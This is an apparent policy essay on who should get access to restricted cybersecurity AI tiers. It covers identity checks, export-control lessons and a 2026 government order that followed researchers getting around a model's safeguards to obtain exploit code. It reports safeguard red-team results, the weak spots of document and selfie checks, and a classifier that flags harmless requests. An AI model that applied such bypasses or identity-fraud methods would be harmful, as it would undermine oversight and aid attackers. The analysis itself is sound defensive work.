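Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage attacks, five times each. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards.

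For attacks like these, a Red Team customer effectively has an unprotected model, so Anthropic relies on choosing customers well and monitoring what they do. To monitor them, it requires customers to let it retain their data, but organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention can temporarily join without it too. Anthropic presumably can't review those organisations' past requests.

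The Defense Access results are encouraging about how well the safeguards limit attackers who get into the lowest tier. But all the test tasks were attacks, so the results don't show how often the safeguards obstruct legitimate work, such as a hospital's security team analysing malware. OpenAI's 2.0% figure for Daybreak Blue has the same limitation. To find out whether its defensive tier is useful, a developer should also test ordinary defensive tasks and publish the share that the safeguards allow.

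### What each admission criterion predicts

OpenAI and Anthropic both consider who applicants are, where they work and what they want to do. Wybitul would add official certificates. These criteria predict different things, and each excludes some people who ought to qualify:

| Criterion | What it predicts | How easily a developer can check it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | A legitimate reason to ask | Hard in fields without a licence, such as security research | Students, hobbyists, people changing careers |
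| Employer | Supervision, and an organisation with something to lose | Easy for a large firm, harder for a new one | Freelancers, volunteers, retired experts |
| Certificate | Training, and sometimes a background check | Easy if the issuer will confirm it | Experts whose country or field doesn't issue one |
| Track record | Skill, and a habit of reporting problems | Easy if the work is public | Beginners, people whose work is secret |
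| Declared project | What the user will ask for | Hard at admission, easier once the developer can compare it with actual use | People who can't predict their work, such as incident responders |

A person's profession and certificates are mostly evidence of competence. Competent people are less likely to cause accidents, but they can do more harm if they intend to. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens would be reassuring mainly if the issuer had also checked the holder's background.

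A track record is the best evidence of how someone behaves when they could do damage. A researcher who has reported 20 vulnerabilities to the companies responsible could have sold each one to criminals instead, though she may have secretly sold others. Anthropic accepts this kind of record from individuals who want Defense Access. OpenAI also looked for a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities when it offered $10 million in credits to security teams.

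Both companies now allow authorised attacks only through an organisation. This makes sense as a way to share the work of supervision, since an employer can watch its staff, dismiss them and be sued if they misuse the model. The requirement gives weaker evidence about any particular employee. It also excludes independent researchers, many of whom find serious vulnerabilities.

A declared project is the only one of the five that limits what an admitted user may do. But a team that responds to break-ins can't predict what it will need months ahead, so its declaration will be vague and nearly useless for spotting misuse.

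How the developer combines the criteria matters as much as which ones it picks. If meeting any one is enough, an attacker will choose whichever is easiest to fake. If applicants must meet all five, a volunteer who maintains widely used software from home will probably fail on employer and certificate, though her work may protect millions of people. Anthropic compromises by accepting several kinds of evidence for Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most attacks, and limiting eligibility to a narrower group where they don't. This seems to me a sensible general approach.

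### A few hand-picked organisations or many defenders

The best argument for limiting access to a small group is that a few organisations maintain software that nearly everyone uses. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, hospitals that use the software become safer too, even if they aren't part of Project Glasswing. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA. The count is rough because, as ETV Bharat notes, it comes from 33 reports by only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. But even a tenth of that number would be a lot for about 200 organisations.

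A small group also means fewer chances to admit the wrong person. Suppose one user in 2,000 misuses the model each year. The developer should then expect one case every four years with 500 users, and ten a year with 20,000. This risk depends on the number of people with access, but developers usually report the number of organisations. If 200 hand-picked organisations each gave access to 100 employees, there would be 20,000 users.

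OpenAI has argued for broad access from the start. In April, it pointed out that many organisations have no security team on duty around the clock, and that smaller teams, non-profits and public institutions also protect systems people depend on. Fixing Linux doesn't help a hospital that never installs the update or that has left a database open to the internet. Someone has to check that hospital's own systems, and there are too many hospitals for an AI developer to choose by hand which ones get access.

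OpenAI's partner programme can help the hospital without giving it access to the restricted models. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how approved firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use the models on their customers' behalf. The developer has to vet the security firm but not the hospital's staff. This works best for organisations that already have a security supplier, but those with the weakest defences often can't afford one.

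Broad admission tends to require automation, because people can't read tens of thousands of applications carefully. An automated check is quick and treats everyone alike, but a human reviewer might notice that ten applicants had described their work in the same words. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully automated admission. OpenAI says it reviews requests before granting access, and Anthropic allows itself days to process applications for its lowest tier and weeks for the next.

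Much of the disagreement depends on what attackers can already use. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. If those models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, keeping defenders out mostly weakens defence. But if the restricted model is far ahead, admitting one wrong person could give an attacker capabilities that aren't available anywhere else.

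Anthropic expected in April that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. If so, limiting access to a hand-picked group mainly gives time to fix the worst flaws first, and the case for keeping the group small weakens every month. Anthropic has accordingly gone from about 50 organisations to open applications in six months. OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its top tier of access, closing Red to individual applicants and requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The two companies started far apart but now have similar arrangements, in which many defenders use models that still refuse most attacks and a smaller number of organisations use models that refuse very little.

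A developer choosing the size of each tier should therefore compare its restricted model with the best open-weight model on the same attack tasks. It should repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model comes out, because a tier that was the right size may become too small within months.

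## Checking that an applicant is who they claim to be

A developer that relies on an applicant's employer, certificates or track record first has to establish that the applicant is who they claim to be. Otherwise a fraudster could pose as a respected security researcher and get access based on the vulnerabilities she has reported.

Developers often buy this check from a specialist. Anthropic chose the US company Persona when it introduced identity verification for some Claude users in April 2026. A full online check has seven steps:

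1. Document capture. The applicant photographs an identity document. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, student cards or digital IDs.
2. Authenticity tests. Software looks for the document's security features and for signs of tampering. The provider may also compare the details with official records.
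3. Live selfie. The applicant takes a photograph or short video of their face. Liveness detection tries to distinguish a person in front of the camera from a mask, a printed photograph or a screen.
4. Face match. Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document.
5. Duplicate and watch-list search. The provider looks for the same person among existing and banned users, and on lists such as those of people under sanctions.
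6. Decision. The provider or the developer accepts the applicant, refuses them or asks them to try again.
7. Appeal. A member of staff reviews the case if the applicant objects.

Anthropic says its check typically takes less than five minutes. Applicants get several attempts, and those who still fail can ask the company to review their case. Anthropic doesn't mention a duplicate or watch-list search, though a company might well choose not to disclose one. Without such a search, someone Anthropic had banned could open a new account and pass again with the same passport.

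Anthropic requires this check of Claude users only in "a small number of cases" where it has seen signs of fraud or abuse, according to a spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. This spares honest users the trouble, but an attacker who avoids showing such signs may never have to prove their identity.

OpenAI requires individuals who want access to Daybreak Blue to verify their identity. If an applicant fails, OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff can't overturn the result or explain which checks produced it. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how they were detected, but it also means an honest applicant whose passport was misread by the software can't find out what went wrong.

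A check on an organisation also has to establish that the person showing the ID acts for it. When OpenAI introduced its organisation check in 2025, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that developers would have to prove their affiliation and that OpenAI would tie each of them to a single organisation. When an enterprise customer applies to Daybreak, OpenAI may vet the organisation instead of individuals, so an employee could get access without showing OpenAI any document.

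### How much a document and a selfie prove

The US standards agency NIST grades identity checks by how much evidence they collect and how carefully the provider tests it. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), part of the SP 800-63-4 standard, define three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3.

The levels rest on three grades of evidence. A student card or a phone account is "fair" evidence, and a driving licence is "strong". "Superior" evidence carries a digital signature that software can trace back to the issuer, as the chip in a modern passport does. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* combine them as follows:

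| Level | Evidence | Link to the applicant | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One item of any grade, with some limits on fair evidence | Face comparison, or another method such as returning a code sent to a validated address | Remote or in person |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | In a remote check, the applicant must show that every item is theirs | Remote or in person |
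| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | As well as checking the evidence, the provider collects and keeps a biometric sample, such as a face image | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |

Under these rules, a photographed driving licence and a matching selfie count as one piece of strong evidence, which is not enough for IAL2. They meet IAL1 only if the provider also checks the applicant's details against an authoritative or credible source, such as the records of the office that issued the licence. A photographed passport is also not enough for IAL2, because a passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider verifies the digital signature in its chip. If the applicant holds the passport against a phone that can read the chip, that one document can supply all the evidence IAL2 requires.

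Anthropic asks for a physical document and a camera. It refuses mobile driving licences, although these can carry a digital signature that is much harder to forge than a printed card. Refusing them makes sense if the provider can only photograph documents, since a picture of a phone screen proves very little. For a vetted tier, a developer could read the document's chip if it has one and ask other applicants for a second form of evidence, such as proof that a bank account is theirs.

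NIST also requires the provider to send a notice to a validated address once an applicant passes the identity check. Developers could copy this cheap precaution, since the notice may be how a victim of identity theft first learns that a stranger has used their name.

### Where the software fails

The best public measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security began in Maryland in 2025. The department tested document checks, face matching and liveness detection separately. It set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each kind of error.

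Document checks did worst. This matters because a forger who puts his own face on a false document can pass the selfie and face match without any trickery, so the authenticity tests are the main obstacle. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents to meet the threshold. One of the other two accepted just under 5.7% of the fraudulent documents, and only the best system met the goal.

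The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents wrongly rejected 0.6% of them, but it accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A developer that chose its supplier by how few honest users complained would probably have picked it. Another system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document.

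Accounts of the sample differ. Biometric Update describes identity documents from Maryland and California, with fakes from a government forensic laboratory. Microblink, which sells document checks, reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states in *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). Either way, the results don't show how well the same software would judge a Kenyan passport or an Italian identity card, though AI developers accept documents from most of the world.

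Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that, after an earlier round of tests, DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and that NIST adopted this figure. This is a lenient standard for a vetted tier. If a system accepts 10% of forgeries, a forger who makes seven independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting in. Real attempts are less independent, because software that rejects one forgery will probably reject a similar one. A developer that allows retries should still limit them, including those made from new accounts.

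Authenticity tests won't detect a fraudster who uses someone else's genuine document, so the face match has to. Face matching did much better than the authenticity tests. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers tried 16 systems on three models of phone. Ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

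The median system made false matches 11 times as often when the impostor and the real owner were demographically similar, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the false-match rate acceptable in such cases. A fraudster who can choose among stolen identities would presumably pick someone of about his own age and appearance, so a developer should ask vendors for the false-match rate between demographically similar people.

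Face matching also gets harder when the provider searches its existing users for duplicates. The department's goal was fewer than one false match in 10,000 comparisons. At a rate of one in 10,000, comparing one new applicant with 20,000 existing users would produce two false matches on average. The provider can use a stricter setting, which will miss more real duplicates, or pay people to review the matches.

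Fraudsters can also combine a stolen identity with a forgery. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that North Korean groups have used software to put their own faces on stolen documents. The name and number on such a document are real, so checking the document against official records won't expose the forgery unless the records include the owner's photograph.

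Liveness detection is meant to stop masks and synthetic faces. The department tested six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the threshold for stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of them and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real people. These figures cover fakes shown to a camera. An attacker may instead feed a doctored video straight into the software. NIST requires separate protection against that when an agent records a video interview.

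None of these tests covers a real person who completes the check for somebody else. The document is genuine, the face matches and the person is alive and present, so even a system that made no errors would accept that person.

### What a false account costs

Error rates show how often an attempt succeeds, but not how much a successful attempt costs the attacker. Researchers have measured that cost directly for one weak kind of check, in which a platform texts a code to each new user. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to verify fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. The sellers receive the codes on banks of SIM cards and virtual numbers.

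In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US. It was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, one success would take about five attempts, which would cost $1.30 at the average US price.

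The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which sellers offer text-message codes, so a developer should give a confirmed phone number almost no weight when it admits people to a vetted tier. The price in Japan, nearly $5, suggests that stricter rules raise costs, but it would deter only someone who needs thousands of accounts. The index covers only text-message codes and has no prices for passing a check of a document and a selfie.

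Developers could track the price of getting past stronger checks in the same way, and revise risk estimates like Clymer and colleagues' whenever the price falls.

### What a determined state achieves

North Korea is the best-documented example of a state defeating identity checks on a large scale. It sends skilled programmers to work remotely for foreign companies under false names, partly to pay for its weapons programmes. The Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one case in which conspirators used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500, between 2021 and 2024. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million.

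The workers needed help inside the United States. New Jersey residents Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang set up shell companies that made the workers look like staff of American businesses. They and other helpers also kept the employers' laptops in their homes and let the workers operate them from abroad. Over about ten weeks in early 2024, an overseas conspirator got into the files of a Californian defence contractor and took data covered by arms export rules. A court sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to nearly eight.

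Other prosecutions show that this kind of fraud has succeeded more than once. The Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man in Kyiv who ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent stolen identities. He managed as many as 871 of these identities. An Arizona case involved 68 stolen identities and 309 American businesses, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*.

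Other companies often vouched for these workers to their employers. Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, quotes Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, who says a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly help the scheme by claiming to have done background checks. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it skipped its own identity check because an applicant's agency or employer claimed to have done one.

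The helpers in the New Jersey case received nearly $700,000 in total, less than $7,000 for each company the workers got into. The payments covered months of hosting laptops and moving money as well as getting past the hiring process, so $7,000 is only a rough upper estimate of the cost of defeating an identity check. That would be a serious expense for the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000, but a government could easily afford it.

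North Korea has responded to stricter identity checks by paying more people to take them for its workers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that North Koreans are paying Americans to appear on camera, verify fraudulent identities and even submit fingerprints. A US court has sentenced a serving soldier for letting North Korean workers use his identity. Meeting applicants in person, as NIST requires at its highest level, would stop a worker in China from posing as an American, but not an American who shows his own papers and later hands over the access.

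These cases can't be used to estimate how often AI developers' identity checks fail, because hiring checks vary, some of the employers may never have compared a live face with a document, and prosecutors describe only the schemes they have found. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) reports officials' warning that remote hiring is open to abuse when the identity check relies on documents that people can forge or steal. An online check for a vetted tier relies on the same kinds of documents, and afterwards there is no manager who might notice that the user seems to be someone else.

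A developer can reasonably claim that a good document-and-selfie check keeps out most casual fraudsters, but not that it keeps out a state's agents. For a model whose misuse by a hostile government would be catastrophic, the developer should assume in its safety case that some verified accounts belong to that government's agents, then show how it would detect them and limit what they could do.

### A fault in OpenAI's own process

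An identity check can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI has acknowledged correcting "a technical issue" in its verification process and removing access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It said the error was its own and told the users to apply again under the current requirements, without guaranteeing that they would regain access.

OpenAI didn't explain what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or how long it lasted. It also didn't say that anyone had wrongly gained access. But the company evidently no longer trusted the results of those checks, and until it removed access, these users could get fewer refusals on cybersecurity work. If the fault let people skip a step, the vendor's error rates would not have applied to them.

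A developer should therefore test its whole process as well as the software it buys, for example by regularly submitting applications that ought to fail. It should also record which version of the check each user passed, so that if it discovers a fault, it can recheck the affected users without suspending everyone. NIST similarly requires providers that offer several ways to reach IAL2 to record which one each person used.

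### What a verified name is good for

Even an error-free identity check would not show what an applicant intends to do. Someone who planned a crime but applied under her own name would pass as easily as anyone else.

The name is still useful because it gives investigators somewhere to start. In the New Jersey case, investigators found the American helpers, and courts jailed them. Eight other defendants were still at large when the Justice Department announced the sentences, and the State Department offered a reward of up to $5 million connected with them and another suspected worker. Records that lead to an accomplice can help because a scheme that depends on local helpers gets harder to run as they go to prison.

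Verifying names can also help a developer enforce a ban, provided that it recognises banned people when they reapply. The developer can keep a document number or face image and search for it whenever someone applies. Persona holds the documents and selfies of Claude users and must delete them within limits that Anthropic sets. Deletion is good for privacy, but if the records needed to recognise someone are deleted before their ban ends, they could regain access with the same passport.

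## Checking organisations and their declared use: lessons from export control

Verifying a person's passport tells a developer very little about the company that person works for. Before admitting an organisation, a developer needs to know who owns it, what it does and whether it will use the model as it has declared. Governments have asked these questions about foreign buyers for decades, because many ordinary products also have military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes these checks as part of controlling exports of dual-use goods, software and technology.

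### How export control vets a buyer

Suppose an American company makes thermal cameras, and a distributor in Dubai orders 40 of them for inspecting buildings. Surveyors and firefighters use such cameras, but so do armies. Vetting the order can involve eight steps:

1. Classification. The exporter looks up the camera on a control list that describes goods by their technical features. The classification and the destination largely determine whether the sale needs a licence.
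2. End-user statement. The buyer signs a document naming the final user, the location and the purpose.
3. Restricted-party lists. The exporter searches government lists for everyone involved in the sale. If the buyer is on the Entity List, for example, the exporter needs a licence even for many goods that it could sell freely to the company next door.
4. Ownership. The exporter finds out who controls the buyer, since a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name.
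5. Red flags. The exporter looks for details that don't fit, such as a buyer who turns down installation and training, or whose final address belongs to a freight company. It has to resolve these doubts before it ships anything.
6. Pre-licence check. US officials may visit the buyer before BIS decides whether to grant a licence.
7. Licence conditions. BIS can attach conditions to its approval, such as a ban on resale.
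8. Post-shipment verification. Officials may visit afterwards to see whether the cameras are where the buyer said they would be.

The visits in steps 6 and 8 are called end-use checks. The visiting officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs that it isn't. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or the officer couldn't find the company.

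BIS can approve a company as a "validated end user", after which exporters may ship specified goods to it without applying for a licence each time. The government can withdraw this approval, and in September 2025 BIS published a rule revoking such authorisations in China. Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there had been able to receive American equipment without licences, which BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes as a "loophole".

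### What the visits find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before a licence decision, and the other 1,786 came after the goods had shipped. In the 2025 calendar year, BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications. BIS also checks exports that don't need a licence, so dividing all 1,840 checks by the number of applications would not give a coverage rate.

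The best picture of the results comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus. Officers made 676 checks related to those countries in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years:

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

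BIS cited the combined figure of almost 20% for the last two groups as a sign that the checks work. The checks did find violations, but officers were more than twice as likely to reach no conclusion as to find evidence of wrongdoing. The figures also don't measure how common diversion is, because BIS tries to visit the riskiest buyers rather than a random sample. In the State Department's separate programme for weapons, just under a third of the cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is about five times the BIS rate, but the two departments check different goods and choose their cases differently, so the gap isn't evidence that arms buyers are less honest than buyers of dual-use goods.

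The auditors doubted that BIS was choosing the right shipments to check. Its eight specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or use the main guidance on what counts as high risk. One looked at transactions from the past year, another went back five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. The auditors also criticised BIS for checking less than 1% of the items exported each year. BIS replied that this comparison includes exports that are outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk, such as farm produce, which seems a fair objection. It added that it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst stationed abroad.

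Follow-up was also weak. BIS is supposed to put every unverified company on an internal watch list within days, so that its next licence application gets a closer look. It never listed 15 of the 94 unverified cases, and it listed another 19 only after the auditors asked. One listing took 706 days. An officer who found that a shipment's supposed Hong Kong recipient had no premises there recommended adding it to the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

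### How AI chips got past the paperwork

Advanced AI chips are a hard test of this system because Chinese buyers want them badly and the United States restricts their sale to China. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They relied on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual smuggling operations, because there is no official count of smuggled chips. The range is so wide that it's hard to tell how well the controls work, but even the lowest figure would be enough to build a substantial computing cluster.

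The biggest known case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through "cut-out companies" in Southeast Asia, intermediaries that appear as the buyer and hide the real one. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Nobody had been convicted when BIS described the case in its annual report.

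A cut-out defeats most of the eight steps. The exporter classifies the servers correctly, but the paperwork gives the wrong destination. A real company signs the end-user statement, and it is on no list because it has never been caught. If its registered owners are local people, an ownership search will probably find nothing suspicious either. The exporter might still notice red flags, such as a young company ordering far more servers than its business could use, but this protection fails if someone senior at the exporter is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here.

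An officer who visits the buyer would be harder to fool, but the officer has to know that the sale warrants a visit and arrive before the servers are moved. BIS also usually tells the foreign government or the company about the visit in advance.

Another problem with lists is that somebody must keep them up to date. BIS added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025. But by July 2026 it had added none since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from a Washington research centre reported by S&P Global (2026). Even with much more frequent updates, a smuggler who can register a new company in a week could stay ahead of the list.

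Sellers also sometimes supply companies that are already on the list. In 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million for exports to listed companies in China. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for exporting chipmaking equipment to a listed company. Both exporters are large American firms that could afford good lawyers, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that buying a list-screening service is enough to keep listed companies out.

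### What carries over to AI customers

An AI developer has a large advantage over a chip exporter because its product never leaves its servers. BIS may learn months later that an exported server has moved, and it can't switch the server off. A developer can log every request, compare it with the customer's declared project and close the account within seconds, all without arranging a site visit.

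Unlike an export control officer, an AI developer has nothing to inspect afterwards. An officer who finds 40 cameras in the buyer's warehouse, with the right serial numbers, has good evidence that the buyer didn't pass them on. A visit can't show this for a model's answer, because the customer can send it to someone else and still keep a copy. The developer can see that a customer asked for a working exploit, but not whether the customer tried it on their own test system or on a hospital's.

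Investigators can also use logs only if the developer still has them. Anthropic requires customers of its Fable model to let it retain their data for 30 days, a policy that it says hurts it with customers. According to the Inspector General's auditors, export cases generally take four to five years to investigate and close. If a developer learned about an attack six months after a customer had used the model to prepare it, routine logs kept for 30 days would already be gone. Developers should therefore keep logs longer for vetted tiers, where the model refuses fewer requests and there are fewer customers to persuade to accept longer retention.

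The scale is also very different, as BIS makes fewer than 2,000 visits a year worldwide, while Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No developer could vet that many customers as BIS vets a buyer of thermal cameras. But a developer could feasibly do so for a tier of a few hundred organisations, visiting or at least telephoning each one before admitting it.

BIS's third rating is worth copying. A developer that can't confirm an applicant's account of itself should record that it doesn't know, rather than settle on yes or no, as developers are often tempted to do. That record would let it give the applicant ordinary access in the meantime and look harder if the applicant applies again under a similar name. The developer also needs to make sure that somebody acts on the record, which BIS failed to do.

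The independence of the people doing the checks matters as well. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department deal with staffing gaps and "potentially conflicting duties" in its monitoring of firearms exports. An AI developer has a more obvious conflict, because it makes money from the customers it is vetting. It would help if the staff who approve organisations didn't report to the sales team.

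Developers have none of the government's enforcement powers. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, with prison sentences totalling 2,668 months. A developer acting alone can at most close an account, sue, or report the customer to the authorities, who may not act. Making a false declaration to a developer is therefore less risky than making one to BIS, so developers have less reason than BIS to trust the declarations they receive.

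### Cloud customers and hidden owners

Renting computing power falls between buying a chip and using a model. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips might rent them from a data centre abroad without any chips crossing a border. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

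Their scheme is manageable because it applies only above a threshold of computing power. Very few customers need tens of thousands of chips for months, so a provider can examine each of them closely. But a skilled attacker may need only a handful of answers from a finished model, so a developer can't identify dangerous customers by how much computing power they use.

The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, make sure foreign resellers did the same, and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which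 would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Ownership rules are meant to catch subsidiaries that look local. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it doesn't offer its models, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent is excluded even if all its staff and servers are in Singapore.

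BIS issued its own rule the same month, extending its restrictions to companies owned 50% or more by certain listed entities. It later paused the rule, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). BIS's rule would cover a joint venture owned exactly half by a listed Chinese company, but Anthropic's ownership threshold alone would not.

Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm that wants access to a model. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the firm, which is under the limit. But the Chinese company can still decide what the firm does, because it controls the holding company, which controls the firm. A developer that cares about control should check for a majority stake at each step of the chain instead of multiplying the percentages, and it should publish which method it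 uses.

Either method works only if the developer can learn who the owners are. A listed company publishes its main shareholders, but a private one may be registered somewhere that keeps owners' names secret, or its named owner may hold the shares for someone else. Anthropic's rule probably works well against large Chinese companies that openly use their own subsidiaries. It will be much less effective against a buyer that hides behind an intermediary, and it can't stop people reselling access into China from accounts that passed every check.

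### The order of June 2026

One attempt to use an official criterion to restrict who could use an AI model lasted 18 days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but only Fable, which has stronger safeguards, was open to the public. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

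At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026), including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter took effect immediately. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

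Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

#### Why the government acted

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

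The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of those it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts nonetheless signed an open letter supporting the company.

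According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration saw Anthropic's attitude as part of the problem, because it believed the company hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, because this kind of letter doesn't require review. The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out that year over military uses of the company's models, which makes the official reasons harder to judge from outside.

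#### How access came back

Mythos returned first, while Fable remained unavailable. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

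He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter that sets out the terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

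Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It promised the government earlier access to test new models and their safeguards, and computing power for joint research. After the controls ended, it was still coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, could have access to Mythos.

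None of these terms requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The government had restricted who could use the model because of a weakness in its safeguards, and it lifted the restriction after Anthropic improved them. Lifting it then made sense, because an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal.

#### Whether access is an export

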